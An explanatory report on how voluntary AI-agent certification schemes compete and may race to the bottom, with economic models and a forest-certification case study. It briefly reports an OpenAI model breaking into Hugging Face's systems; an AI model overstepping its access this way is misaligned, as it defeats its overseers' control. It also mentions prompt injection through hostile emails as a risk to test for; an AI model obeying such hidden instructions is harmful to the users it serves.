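# Competition among voluntary standards for AI agents and the risk of a race to the bottom

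## What AI agent standards are and how they come to compete

Voluntary standards for AI agents are published requirements that a company may choose to meet to show customers that its product is safe, secure or well managed. Their owners include an insurance startup, card networks, software marketplaces, professional bodies and government agencies, and several compete for the same vendors as clients. This competition can become a race to the bottom, in which standard owners or auditors lower their requirements to win clients. It can also lead to ratcheting up, in which comparison with rivals pushes owners to raise their requirements.

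An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or other software, with limited human direction at each step. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent can look up the order, decide whether the customer qualifies and send the money. A week's trial will reveal little to a shop that wants to buy such an agent. Agents act on text they come across, including instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. A serious failure might occur only once in fifty thousand refunds. The vendor may also replace the underlying model a month after the sale, leaving the shop with a system it never tested.

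Firms that already run agents are not much better placed, because many cannot say how many agents they have or what each one is allowed to do, according to Constantin (2026), in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*. After an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the security firm OPAQUE said that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force or what the system did (quoted in Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard*, 2026). Buyers therefore look for outside assessments.

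### One vendor's route to a certificate

Tallis, an imagined company, sells a refund agent to online shops. A large retailer likes the product, but its security team will not sign without a certificate. Tallis needs a scheme, which is a standard together with the arrangements for checking and certifying that applicants meet it. The scheme owner writes the rules and decides who may audit under them. Tallis obtains the text and agrees with its auditor on a scope, which sets out the product, version and uses to be covered. The scope matters because a certificate for head-office procedures is not evidence of how the agent handles a forged receipt.

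The auditor that checks whether Tallis meets the standard usually needs accreditation, which is formal recognition that it is competent and impartial. For the older international standards, a national accreditation body grants this. A young scheme often approves its own auditors, so the same organisation is responsible for both expanding the scheme and policing it.

The auditor then reads Tallis's policies, interviews staff and pulls a sample of records. If the scheme calls for tests of the agent itself, the auditor or a specialist laboratory sends it hostile emails and contradictory orders and counts how often it pays out wrongly. Tallis fixes any failures, and the testers test the agent again.

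Under many management standards, the auditing firm issues the certificate. HITRUST, a US company that certifies information security, has an outside assessor test the controls but handles quality assurance, scoring and certification itself, according to its *Addressing the AI Security Chasm*. This central check makes it harder for clients to get certified just because their assessor is lenient. HITRUST advertises a "99.62% breach-free rate" among its certified environments on the same page. That figure covers certified environments in general, and careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate, so it is weak evidence of how certification affects an agent's security.

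Tallis pays for nearly all of this, including the auditor's fee, any fee to the scheme owner, and probably a consultant. The retailer, which relies on the result, pays nothing directly. Economists call this arrangement issuer-pays because the party being assessed pays for the assessment. Tallis can get quotes from several auditors, or compare several schemes, and choose the one most likely to approve it at the lowest cost. This is forum shopping, and it doesn't require bad faith, since a small company with one big customer waiting will ask which certificate is quickest to get.

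### Protocols, management systems, behaviour tests and marketplace rules

People use the word "standard" for things with quite different purposes. A technical protocol specifies how programs communicate or what they record. One example is the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. Engineers can check conformity by running the software, but an agent can follow the protocol and still order the wrong payment.

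Management-system standards require a firm to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, keep records and review its own performance. ISO/IEC 42001, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, is one example. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, covers similar practices but doesn't offer a certificate. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) classes NIST's framework as process-based, meaning that it calls for procedures without ensuring particular outcomes. Auditors can verify procedures fairly easily, but Schiff warns that this approach risks box-ticking.

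Tests of an agent's behaviour come closest to what the retailer wants to know. AIUC-1, an agent standard tied to insurance, includes such tests. Schiff warns that outcome-based standards may be hard to audit and open to gaming. Agents make both problems worse, because a vendor can tune its product to a known set of attacks, and later attacks will differ.

Marketplace rules are the conditions a platform sets for listing an agent. They are platform-tied standards, meaning standards set or enforced by a company that controls access to a market. A vendor cannot switch to a more lenient reviewer and still sell on the same marketplace.

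Two of these standards compete when a buyer would accept either for the same purpose. If the retailer would accept either an AIUC-1 certificate or HITRUST's AI certificate as proof of security, Tallis will buy only one. A protocol and a management-system certificate serve different purposes, so Tallis can have both. Each marketplace has its own rules, so selling on two means going through two reviews. Some owners design their standard to be used with others. EC-Council's *ADG* presents the company's framework as a practical way to do the work that ISO/IEC 42001 certification or the EU AI Act requires, with extra layers for agents. Credo AI, which sells governance software, has built AIUC-1 into its product as a path to independent audit.

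A crosswalk maps the requirements of one standard onto those of another, so a vendor can reuse its evidence. This makes it cheaper to add a second certificate, but also to drop the first and switch. Mutual recognition goes further, with one scheme accepting another's certificate as meeting its own requirements. If the two differ in strictness, vendors have a strong reason to get certified under the less strict one. Even standards with compatible requirements compete for the same compliance budget, which at a company like Tallis may cover only one audit a year.

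### The schemes as of December 2026

Schiff analysed more than 500 AI standards and found that governments, industry groups and professional bodies all have reasons to add more. Whoever sets the accepted benchmark gains influence over the technology, and companies may hope to head off heavier regulation. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, add that companies are unsure which standards to follow and even which firms to hire to do the checking.

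SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) announced that seven standards organisations, including NIST, had formed a coordination group called MOSAIC in April 2026 to reduce fragmentation. The members plan to agree on definitions of basic terms such as safety, security and risk, and the security project OWASP AI Exchange contributed a shared taxonomy that links controls across their standards. This should spare practitioners some confusion. However, the announced steps don't include a common minimum level of strictness, and the founding members don't include any insurers, card networks or marketplaces.

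Of the several smaller entrants that arrived in 2026, TRACE has produced the most. It is a format for recording which model an agent ran, in what environment and under which policies, with the computer's hardware backing the record. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. TRACE has an initial specification and a reference library, which Decipher reported was downloaded nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks. Automated systems account for many downloads of any such library, so the number is a poor guide to how much of the market uses TRACE. The records can serve as evidence for an auditor, but they don't show whether the recorded policy was a good one.

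EC-Council, a company known for cybersecurity training, published version 1.0 of its ADG (Adopt, Defend, Govern) framework in May. EC-Council's *An AI governance framework for everyone who touches the stack* (2026) offers twelve controls, free crosswalks, a self-assessment for organisations that takes about five minutes and a skills badge for individuals that takes about twenty. It describes no outside audit of products. EC-Council (2026) released version 2.0 on 1 October and offered the crosswalks free to governments, regulators and standards bodies. IT Brief New Zealand reported that EC-Council introduced three AI certifications alongside the framework, so the free framework probably helps to sell courses.

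The AI Trust and Security Consortium has so far mostly made promises. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), it launched on 11 August with a cap of 50 members, all senior security or technology staff, who are to write reference architectures, control frameworks and governance models for boards. That account mentions no finished standard. The launch announcement, *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026), calls the body independent and peer-governed, but a company, Trust3 AI, issued it. That does not prove the company controls the consortium, but prospective members might want to ask whether it does.

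The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's digital agency, opened a focus group on trustworthy agents on 9 July. Constantin explains that the ITU uses such groups to gather experts before any formal standard exists, so vendors have no standard to meet yet. The Open Secure AI Alliance has a proposal, SAFE, for structured reviews after AI incidents. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists the evidence an investigator would preserve, including prompts, tool calls, credentials and approval events.

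| Scheme or initiative | Owner | Subject | Method of checking | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, an insurance startup | An individual agent | Independent audit and technical tests | Insurance and certification |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | How an organisation manages AI | Audit by an accredited firm | Sales of the text, members' dues; auditors keep the audit fees |
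| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | How an organisation manages AI risk | None; organisations apply it themselves | Public money |
| AI Security Certification | HITRUST | Security controls around an AI system | Outside assessor, then central review and scoring | Fees from assessed firms |
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association | AI controls in 18 domains | Self-assessment or outside audit | Members' dues, training, certification |
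| Payment rules for agents | Card networks, Google, FIDO Alliance | Purchases that agents make | Technical checks during payment | Payment business; FIDO members' dues |
| Marketplace reviews | Marketplace operators | Agents and add-ons on sale there | Operator's own review | The operator's wider business |
| TRACE | Linux Foundation | Record of what an agent ran | Hardware-backed cryptographic record | Corporate members |
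| ADG 2.0 | EC-Council | An organisation's AI controls | Self-assessment | Training and exams |
| AI Trust and Security Consortium | Its members | AI in large companies | None at launch | Unclear |
| ITU focus group | ITU | Identity and control of agents | None yet | Governments and other ITU members |
| SAFE | Open Secure AI Alliance | Reviews of AI incidents | None; a proposal | Unclear |

An owner's sources of income give a rough idea of where pressure on it might come from. HITRUST loses a fee when a vendor chooses another standard, but NIST does not. An owner that sells insurance can also lose money if its standard is too lax, because it may have to pay for the resulting failures. Sponsors may exert subtler pressure. MeriTalk reported that the founding premier sponsors of the Coalition for Secure AI, which hosts the technical work on TRACE, included Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and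 that its other founding sponsors included Anthropic and OpenAI. Firms that pay for the drafting of a standard may be reluctant to make it strict for themselves, although they also know the technology best.

### Where a race can start

Scheme owners compete for vendors. An owner that drops an expensive test, or accepts a self-assessment where it used to require an audit, may win vendors from a rival. Outsiders can often see these changes in the published text.

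Auditors under a single scheme also compete with each other, and their audits can become less strict while the standard's text stays the same. An auditor might send two people for two days instead of four for a week, sample ten records instead of fifty, and accept an explanation it would once have questioned. The certificate looks the same to the retailer. This race is harder to detect than one between scheme owners, and it can affect even a scheme with good rules.

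Firms can also loosen their own rules because a rival has done so, or might. Some AI developers allow for this in their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a dangerous model would need. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, but two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still assessed a new model under it. In the July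 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the commitments that depend on rivals mostly push Anthropic toward more caution. If Anthropic holds a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could put it in place at no more effort or cost than that competitor, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying. These commitments do not cover a close rival with weak safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place. The current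 policy keeps a pause as an option and sets out recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic expects to meet in some areas but says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic's reason is that a lone pause could let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, a situation it says has not yet arisen. Anthropic has thus loosened its written policy by giving up an unconditional promise in anticipation of what rivals may do, but this does not establish whether its actual safeguards have weakened.

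### A race to the bottom or a cheaper standard

A lower price or a shorter rulebook is not by itself evidence of a race to the bottom. Suppose a competitor of Tallis sells an agent that drafts replies for a human to send and cannot handle money. A light scheme with a self-assessment may be enough for that agent, and making the vendor pay for a full audit would waste money and perhaps keep a harmless product off the market. HITRUST already sells security assessments at several levels (e1, i1 and r2), and offering the lightest does not necessarily undermine the heaviest.

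The term "race to the bottom" fits when standards become less stringent for the same risk because an owner or auditor wants to win or keep clients. Stringency is how much a standard demands beyond what firms would do anyway, including how strictly auditors check compliance. An owner can drop a useless control, or replace a slow manual test with a better automatic one, without reducing stringency. Stringency can also fall while the rulebook gets longer, if auditors stop checking compliance.

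Researchers could test for this by submitting the same refund agent to two auditors, or to one auditor in successive years, and comparing the findings. They could also check whether an owner's revisions cluster after a rival launches, and whether pass rates rise while incidents among certified agents do not fall. A rising pass rate alone would be ambiguous, since it could also mean that vendors have learned to build better agents.

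Buyers may mistake a less demanding certificate for a stricter one. If retailers accept the drafting-agent badge for agents that send money, vendors will gradually move to the cheaper scheme even though no owner has changed its standard. At that point the problem is the label, and a clearer statement of scope might fix it. It becomes a race to the bottom if the owner of the stricter standard then weakens its own tests to win those vendors back.

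## What economic models predict when standards compete

If a retailer will accept either of two certificates, a vendor like Tallis has little reason to pay for the stricter one. Economists have studied this choice mostly in models of technical standards and environmental labels. Competition weakens standards in some of these models, but in others a second standard adds to the benefits of the first. The outcome depends largely on what buyers know about each certificate and how much compliance costs different vendors.

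### Why weaker products need stricter certifiers

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, modelled a sponsor who owns a technology or an idea and wants users to adopt it. Users cannot judge its quality on their own, so the sponsor asks a certifier to endorse it. The certifier both sets the standard and checks whether it is met. Schemes for AI agents often split these jobs between a scheme owner and an auditor.

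Certifiers differ in bias, which is the weight they give to the sponsor's profit relative to users' benefit. The sponsor may also offer concessions, which are terms that help users at its own expense, such as a lower price or free use of a patent. For Tallis, a concession might be a cap on the refunds its agent can send without human approval. The sponsor chooses a certifier and a level of concessions. The certifier then examines the product and decides whether to endorse it, and users decide whether to adopt it.

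Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006) restate the model as a formula in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. A user's benefit is *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* is the product's visible appeal, *b* is hidden quality that only the certifier discovers, and *c* is the value of the concessions. The certifier endorses the product if this sum, plus the sponsor's profit multiplied by the certifier's bias, is at least zero. A heavily biased certifier will therefore endorse some products that are bad for users. Users know this and discount its endorsement.

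Suppose, for illustration, that hidden quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it averages zero. A product with a visible appeal of −0.2 is not worth adopting without an endorsement. If a certifier rejects the worst fifth of such products, the rest have an average hidden quality of 0.2, which is just enough to persuade users. A product with an appeal of −0.4 needs a certifier that rejects the worst 40%. If that product comes with a concession worth 0.1, rejecting the worst 30% is enough.

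The sponsor trades off the chance of approval against how convincing that approval would be. A sponsor with a weak product has to accept a strict certifier and offer generous concessions to convince anyone, while a sponsor with an attractive product can go to a friendly certifier and concede little. An unknown company like Tallis might therefore need a demanding certificate, even if a well-regarded software firm could sell the same kind of agent with a lenient one. Lenient certificates among reputable vendors are thus poor evidence of a race to the bottom.

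A certifier can also be too lenient to be useful. In *Certifying New Technologies*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) found that a certifier is effective only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. Lerner and Tirole also examined the effects of regulating these choices in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, an earlier version of the forum-shopping paper. They found that regulation could not improve on the private outcome for mildly attractive products, and that partial regulation made society worse off when products were attractive.

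These reassuring results depend on users knowing how biased each certifier is. If they don't, a sponsor can take a weak product to the friendliest certifier and still look respectable. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2010) studied buyers who are unsure what standard a label represents, and found that even a little uncertainty can reduce or eliminate a label's value to firms. Buyers become most suspicious of a label when it appears on a product with a bad reputation, and having more labels makes the problem worse. This undermines the remedy in the forum-shopping model, because buyers may doubt that a certificate is strict when it is held by the vendor that most needs a strict one.

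### Testing the model on standards bodies

Chiao and colleagues tested the model on 59 standards organisations, mostly in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. They collected the rules in force in October 2002 from charters, websites, surveys and interviews. They scored each organisation's friendliness to sponsors from zero to four, giving one point each for being a special-interest group, having only corporate members, approving standards by simple majority and being founded after 1995. A separate score measured the concessions each organisation demanded, mainly commitments to license patents on favourable terms and to accept a formal process for disputes.

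The two scores had a correlation of −0.53, so organisations that were friendlier to sponsors tended to demand less of them, as the model predicts. Organisations that required royalty-free licences had an average friendliness score of 0.6, against 1.6 for the others. The relationship held when Chiao and colleagues controlled for the technologies involved. They also found friendlier organisations in fields with more mature standards. They used maturity as a proxy for an attractive technology, which is rough because a mature field can still produce a poor proposal.

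Only about one organisation in ten in the study had a royalty-free rule or a formal dispute process, so those comparisons rest on few cases. The sample came from existing lists and left out organisations that had already failed. Patent terms are also quite different from safety tests. The results support the idea that sponsors and standards bodies sort themselves by strictness, but they don't show whether the resulting standards were any good.

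When there are only a few certifiers, the relationship between friendliness and concessions can disappear or even reverse, because a friendly certifier may have to demand large concessions to make weak products credible, while a strict one may ask for little to attract strong sponsors. Chiao and colleagues found a weaker relationship in fields with fewer standards bodies, although splitting 59 organisations in two leaves little data in each half. The market for agent certificates is probably closer to the case with few certifiers. Only four of the twelve schemes and initiatives compared earlier offer an outside audit or assessment, so a vendor cannot choose from a full range between lenient and strict.

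### A strict label and a lax label in the same market

In the forum-shopping model, sponsors choose among certifiers whose biases are fixed. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) instead models two label owners that set their standards in response to each other. One is a non-governmental organisation (NGO) that wants to maximise total environmental improvement, and the other is an industry association that wants to maximise its members' total profits. The motivating case was forestry, where the industry-backed SFI label followed the NGO-backed FSC.

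Every firm in the model can improve its product, but some can do so more cheaply than others. Consumers pay more for a greener product, though each further improvement adds less to the price. They cannot see the improvement and rely on the label, which is always accurate. A firm adopts a label if the higher price covers its costs. Raising the standard gets more improvement out of the firms that stay but drives away those that barely gained from the label.

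If only one label existed, the NGO would set a stricter standard than the industry association under most common patterns of costs. When both labels exist, the industry association usually sets a weaker standard than it would alone. This brings in firms that previously had no label, but it also attracts firms that would otherwise have met the NGO's standard. The net effect depends on how many firms come from each group and whether the NGO changes its own standard.

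In the simplest case, firms' costs are spread evenly across a range. The table gives Fischer and Lyon's results for one such range. Total improvement here is each standard multiplied by the share of firms that meet it.

| Labels available | NGO standard (share of firms) | Industry standard (share of firms) | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGO only | 9.00 (15.6%) | None | 1.40 |
| Industry only | None | 2.16 (43.2%) | 0.94 |
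| Both | 9.00 (8.4%) | 1.53 (42.3%) | 1.40 |

The industry label raises the share of firms with a label from about a sixth to half, but it also takes almost half of the NGO's participants. The environmental improvement lost when those firms switch exactly equals what the newly labelled firms add, so uptake alone would be a misleading measure of environmental benefit.

In Fischer and Lyon's simulations, whether adding an industry label to an NGO label did more good depended on how costs varied among firms. Two labels tended to do less good than the NGO label alone when most firms had similar costs, or when most could improve cheaply and only a few could not. In those cases, a strict NGO label could already reach most of the industry, so the second label mainly gave firms an easier option. Two labels did more good when a few firms could improve cheaply and most could not. The NGO could then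 keep a high standard for those few firms while the industry label got some improvement from the rest.

The outcome also depends on what consumers will pay for. In one simulation, they paid well for small improvements but little extra for larger ones. When the industry label was introduced, the NGO's share fell from 80% of firms to 20%, the NGO loosened its standard, and total improvement dropped sharply. In another, the price rose more steadily with quality, so the NGO's stricter label kept more of its appeal. Its share still fell, from 16% to 5%, but the NGO tightened its standard and total improvement rose. Across all the simulations, total improvement fell whenever the NGO loosened its standard, and sometimes fell even when the NGO tightened it.

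Fischer and Lyon suggest that competition between standards may be useful early in an industry's life, when only a few specialist firms know how to improve, and harmful later, when most firms have learned. The same could happen with agents. If only a few vendors can currently defend an agent against hostile emails, a modest second standard might lead the others to improve somewhat. Once good defences are cheap and widely available, the modest standard would mostly let vendors avoid using them. In this model, adding an industry label to an NGO label never lowers industry profits, so an industry has a reason to launch one whether or not it does any good.

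### What changes when labels have tiers

An owner can try to serve both kinds of firm by offering several levels, as HITRUST does with its security assessments. Fischer and Lyon (2016), in *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, examined this with a simpler set of firms, which have either low or high costs of improvement. A basic tier lets high-cost firms take part, but it also tempts low-cost firms to settle for less, so an NGO has to make the top tier less demanding to keep them there. When the cost gap is wide, an NGO without rivals therefore prefers two tiers if most firms have high costs and a single strict standard if most have low costs.

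When an NGO and an industry association both offer tiers, the model's only stable outcome sets each tier at the level most profitable for the firms using it. This protects the environment less than the NGO would alone. If the NGO asks more of the low-cost firms, the industry association can attract them with a more profitable top tier, which is half as demanding as the strictest single standard these firms could meet without losing money.

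The NGO still has some influence over the basic tier. An industry association acting alone would set that tier very low, to stop products with the basic label from pulling down the price of better ones. The NGO can attract the high-cost firms with a somewhat higher basic tier, and the association cannot win them back. Competition therefore leads to a higher minimum standard than an industry label alone, but less total protection than an NGO label alone. The result also holds when new producers can enter the market, according to the published version, *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* (2019).

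Fischer and Lyon show that the two owners could improve on this outcome by cooperating. Agreeing on tiers that are further apart, with more effort from the low-cost firms, could increase profits without reducing environmental benefits. They acknowledge that many real labels have a single level, even though their model favours tiers under competition. Buyers may find several levels confusing, or owners may find them expensive to run. If the retailer sees only a two-tier scheme's logo and not the tier, the problem of indistinguishable certificates returns.

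Competition can also distort the scope of standards. *Inefficient NGO labels* models competition among NGO schemes alone. In the model, the market produces the wrong mix of schemes, and an established NGO may narrow its label to keep competitors out. A set of standards can therefore be poor even when every owner has good intentions.

### How a market can tip to one standard

Some standards, like telephones, become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call a network effect. A certificate can work in a similar way. If many retailers ask for the same one, more vendors will get it, more auditors will learn to assess it, and other retailers will find it the easiest one to require in their own contracts. The market may then tip, meaning that nearly everyone moves to one standard because others use it.

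*Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) describes the incentives with a two-firm game. Each firm gains a private benefit from using its preferred technology and a coordination benefit if both use the same one. Suppose the private benefit is 1 and the coordination benefit is 2. If a firm expects its rival to use the rival's preferred technology, it gets 2 by adopting that technology and 1 by keeping its own, so it adopts the rival's. The rival faces the same choice, so the firms could settle on either technology.

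If this reasoning applies to certificates, a lax one that arrives early can hold the market even when most vendors and buyers would prefer a stricter one, because nobody wants to switch alone. The same reluctance would protect a strict certificate that gets ahead from a cheaper rival. The early choices of a few large buyers could therefore have lasting effects.

However, markets often fail to tip. Even in this game, both firms may hold out, each hoping the other will give way. With the numbers above, the firms choose the same technology only three times in eight in the equilibrium where each randomises. A match becomes less likely as the private benefit grows, and that benefit is large for a scheme owner whose income comes from its own certificate. Simcoe and Watson also discuss cases in which one firm wants compatibility and the other doesn't. A court or a major customer can sometimes settle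 such cases by insisting on compatibility.

*Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) distinguishes competition to establish a standard from ordinary competition within one. If the market tips to a single agent standard, its owner no longer has to lower the requirements to attract vendors, but its auditors still compete with one another.

### A worked example with a gatekeeper

This invented example combines the main forces in these models. Tallis, an agent vendor, can buy a strict certificate for 10 or a lax one for 3. Buyers who can tell the two apart will pay an extra 14 for an agent with the strict certificate and an extra 5 for one with the lax certificate. Other buyers will pay the same extra amount, *m*, for either. Let *d* be the share of buyers who can tell the certificates apart. A gatekeeper, such as a marketplace, might also admit only vendors with the strict certificate,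 and this access is worth *g* to Tallis.

Tallis's average return from each certificate, after paying for it, is:

- Strict: 14*d* + *m*(1 − *d*) + *g* − 10
- Lax: 5*d* + *m*(1 − *d*) − 3

The strict return minus the lax return is 9*d* + *g* − 7, so the strict certificate pays better when 9*d* + *g* > 7. The amount *m* cancels out, but it still affects whether Tallis wants a certificate at all.

Without a gatekeeper, Tallis chooses the strict certificate only if *d* exceeds 7/9, or about 0.78. It still chooses the lax one if seven buyers in ten can tell the certificates apart. This condition is demanding, given that informed buyers value the strict certificate at well above its cost. With a gatekeeper, access must be worth more than 7 if no buyers can tell the certificates apart, but only more than 2.5 if half can. Informed buyers and a gatekeeper can thus partly substitute for each other.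 The gatekeeper only helps if it refuses the lax certificate, because *g* drops out of the comparison if it accepts both.

The example also shows how hard it can be for the owner of a strict scheme to respond to a rival's price cut. If the lax scheme cuts its price from 3 to 1, the cost gap rises from 7 to 9, and without a gatekeeper the strict certificate cannot be more profitable than the lax one, even when every buyer is informed. The strict scheme's owner could respond by making its tests cheaper or dropping some.

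### Where AI agents may not fit the models

Fischer and Lyon assume that label owners want either environmental benefits or profits for the firms they certify. They exclude models in which the certifier maximises its own profit, because environmental certifiers are often non-profits that struggle to stay solvent. In those models, including one by Alessandro Lizzeri, a profit-seeking certifier sets a low standard and charges high fees. Several owners of agent standards are companies, so the excluded models may be more relevant to them.

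Honest auditing is a more serious assumption. Fischer and Lyon assume that labels are always accurate, and Lerner and Tirole assume that users know how far to trust each certifier. Research on auditors paid by the firms they audit gives reason to doubt both. In the worked example, suppose an auditor skips most of the tests and sells the strict certificate for 5. The cost gap falls from 7 to 2, and Tallis prefers the strict certificate whenever 9*d* + *g* is above 2. Uptake of the strict certificate rises because the auditor has skipped most of the tests. A gatekeeper that looks only at the certificate adds to the demand for it.

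The models also treat quality as something a certifier can establish once. If Tallis changes the model behind its agent after the audit, informed buyers have less reason to pay 14. Regular retesting could keep the certificate meaningful, but if it added 3 to the cost of the strict certificate and nothing to the lax one, the strict certificate would cost 10 more than the lax one. Without a gatekeeper, it would then not be the better choice even if buyers were fully informed.

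Finally, the buyer of an agent may not suffer most of the harm it causes, whereas in the forum-shopping model the people who decide whether to adopt a product are also the ones who benefit from its quality. A retailer that buys a refund agent may lose money when the agent pays out wrongly, but shoppers bear much of the harm when it leaks their data or refuses a valid refund. Suppose this halves the extra amount that informed retailers will pay for the strict certificate over the lax one, from 9 to 4.5. Even if every retailer is fully informed, 4.5 doesn't cover the cost gap of 7, and a gatekeeper would have to add more than 2.5. Making retailers compensate their customers in full could restore some of the lost demand for the strict certificate.

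## Forest certification and the rivalry between FSC and SFI

Forestry was the motivating case for Fischer and Lyon's two-label model. A strict scheme and an industry scheme have competed there for about thirty years, and the strict one, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), came first. *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007) recounts how governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio failed to agree on a binding forest convention, and many leading environmental groups turned to labels instead. These groups and their allies founded the FSC in 1993. They hoped that buyers would favour timber from well-managed forests, which would give landowners a reason to improve even where governments were weak.

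FSC's ten principles cover matters such as workers' rights, Indigenous peoples' rights and forests of high conservation value. An owner who wants the label hires an independent certifying body. According to *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015), that body audits the forest before certifying it and inspects it every year of the certificate's five-year term. Manufacturers and traders need a separate chain-of-custody certificate to pass the label on to their customers.

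The American Forest & Paper Association, the US industry's trade body, responded with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) describes SFI as a more industry-friendly alternative to FSC. SFI drew on ISO's flexible management-system standards. It relied at first on companies' own reports and added independent audits later. Environmental groups and large buyers were slower to support it than forest companies were.

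### Who governs the schemes and who pays

FSC's members belong to three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests. More than 1,200 members from over 90 countries elect the board and vote on changes to the system, according to FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). At the General Assembly in October 2025, they voted on 36 motions and passed 16. The chambers make it hard for timber companies to loosen a rule without support from the other members, or for campaigners to tighten one without support from companies.

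SFI is now a non-profit organisation separate from the trade association. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* describes both schemes as balancing environmental, social and economic interests and finds them very similar in many respects. Both also get much of their income from fees that certified companies pay, so each loses income when a large landowner leaves.

The Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) connects SFI to a worldwide system. PEFC began as a European body, dropped "Europe" from its name in 2003 and became an umbrella for national schemes, including SFI and a Canadian scheme called CSA. It checks each national scheme against a common benchmark and treats that scheme's certificates as its own, which is a form of mutual recognition. A sawmill in Germany can therefore count SFI wood as PEFC wood. PEFC's international members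 include the Building and Wood Workers' International, a union federation, but most are forest and paper companies, such as Weyerhaeuser, Suzano and Stora Enso, or their associations.

### How much forest each scheme covers

FSC reported 171.4 million hectares of certified forest for 2025, up 7.4% in a year. PEFC (2025) reported 296.0 million hectares for December 2025, of which SFI accounted for 144.9 million, almost half. About four-fifths of SFI's area is in Canada, although the US forest industry created the scheme.

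Adding the FSC and PEFC totals would count some forests twice, because many owners hold both certificates. The two organisations jointly estimated the overlap at about 95 million hectares in mid-2020 (PEFC, 2021). Both later suspended their certificates in Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, which probably removed a lot of doubly certified land. Textile Exchange, a non-profit that tracks fibre production, estimated that about 1.5% of the world's forests held both certificates in 2024, which is roughly 60 million hectares. If the overlap has changed little since, the two systems together cover a little over 400 million hectares.

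More than a third of FSC-certified forest area also has a PEFC certificate, whereas in the two-label model each firm chooses only one label. An owner with both certificates has to meet the stricter rule on every point, so the second label can bring in more customers but can't be used to avoid the first one's demands.

PEFC covers more forest, but FSC has far more companies in its supply chain, with 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates against PEFC's 13,977. A certificate may cover a small printer or a multinational, so the counts are a poor measure of wood volume. They suggest that FSC is stronger among firms that sell to the public and PEFC among landowners, as one might expect given that campaigners built FSC and forest owners built PEFC.

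Landowners can also leave FSC. The German state of Hesse decided to withdraw more than 340,000 hectares of state forest. *Indicator*, from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), gives this as the main reason its measure of sustainable forestry fell by almost four percentage points in 2024. PEFC already covered more than 70% of German forest by 2020, so an owner there who leaves FSC can often still offer buyers a PEFC certificate.

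### What the two rulebooks required

Judge-Lord and colleagues compared the US versions of both standards from 2008 to 2016. The table gives some of the differences they recorded.

| Issue | FSC in the US | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent, on public and private land | A written policy that commits the company to recognise and respect their rights |
| Clearing forest for other uses | Prohibited, except in limited areas with clear and lasting conservation benefits | No specific policy |
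| Old-growth forest | Normally mapped for conservation; only restoration work on public land | Support for conservation programmes; no duty to identify or restore old growth |
| Threatened species | Survey for vulnerable species or assume that they are present | A programme to protect them at known sites |

The row on Indigenous peoples shows that two standards can cover the same subject but require very different things. A company can write a policy on respecting rights in an afternoon, but seeking a community's consent may take months of meetings, and the community may refuse. The rule on species has a similar gap, because a company that protects only known sites has no reason to look for new ones.

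Rules on clearcuts and logging near streams are harder to compare. FSC and SFI had different limits on clearcut size in 2016, but parts of FSC's US standard vary by region (FSC US, 2018). A rule for steep land on the Pacific coast may not suit flat pine plantations in the Southeast. A fair comparison has to go region by region, which few buyers of paper or plywood will attempt.

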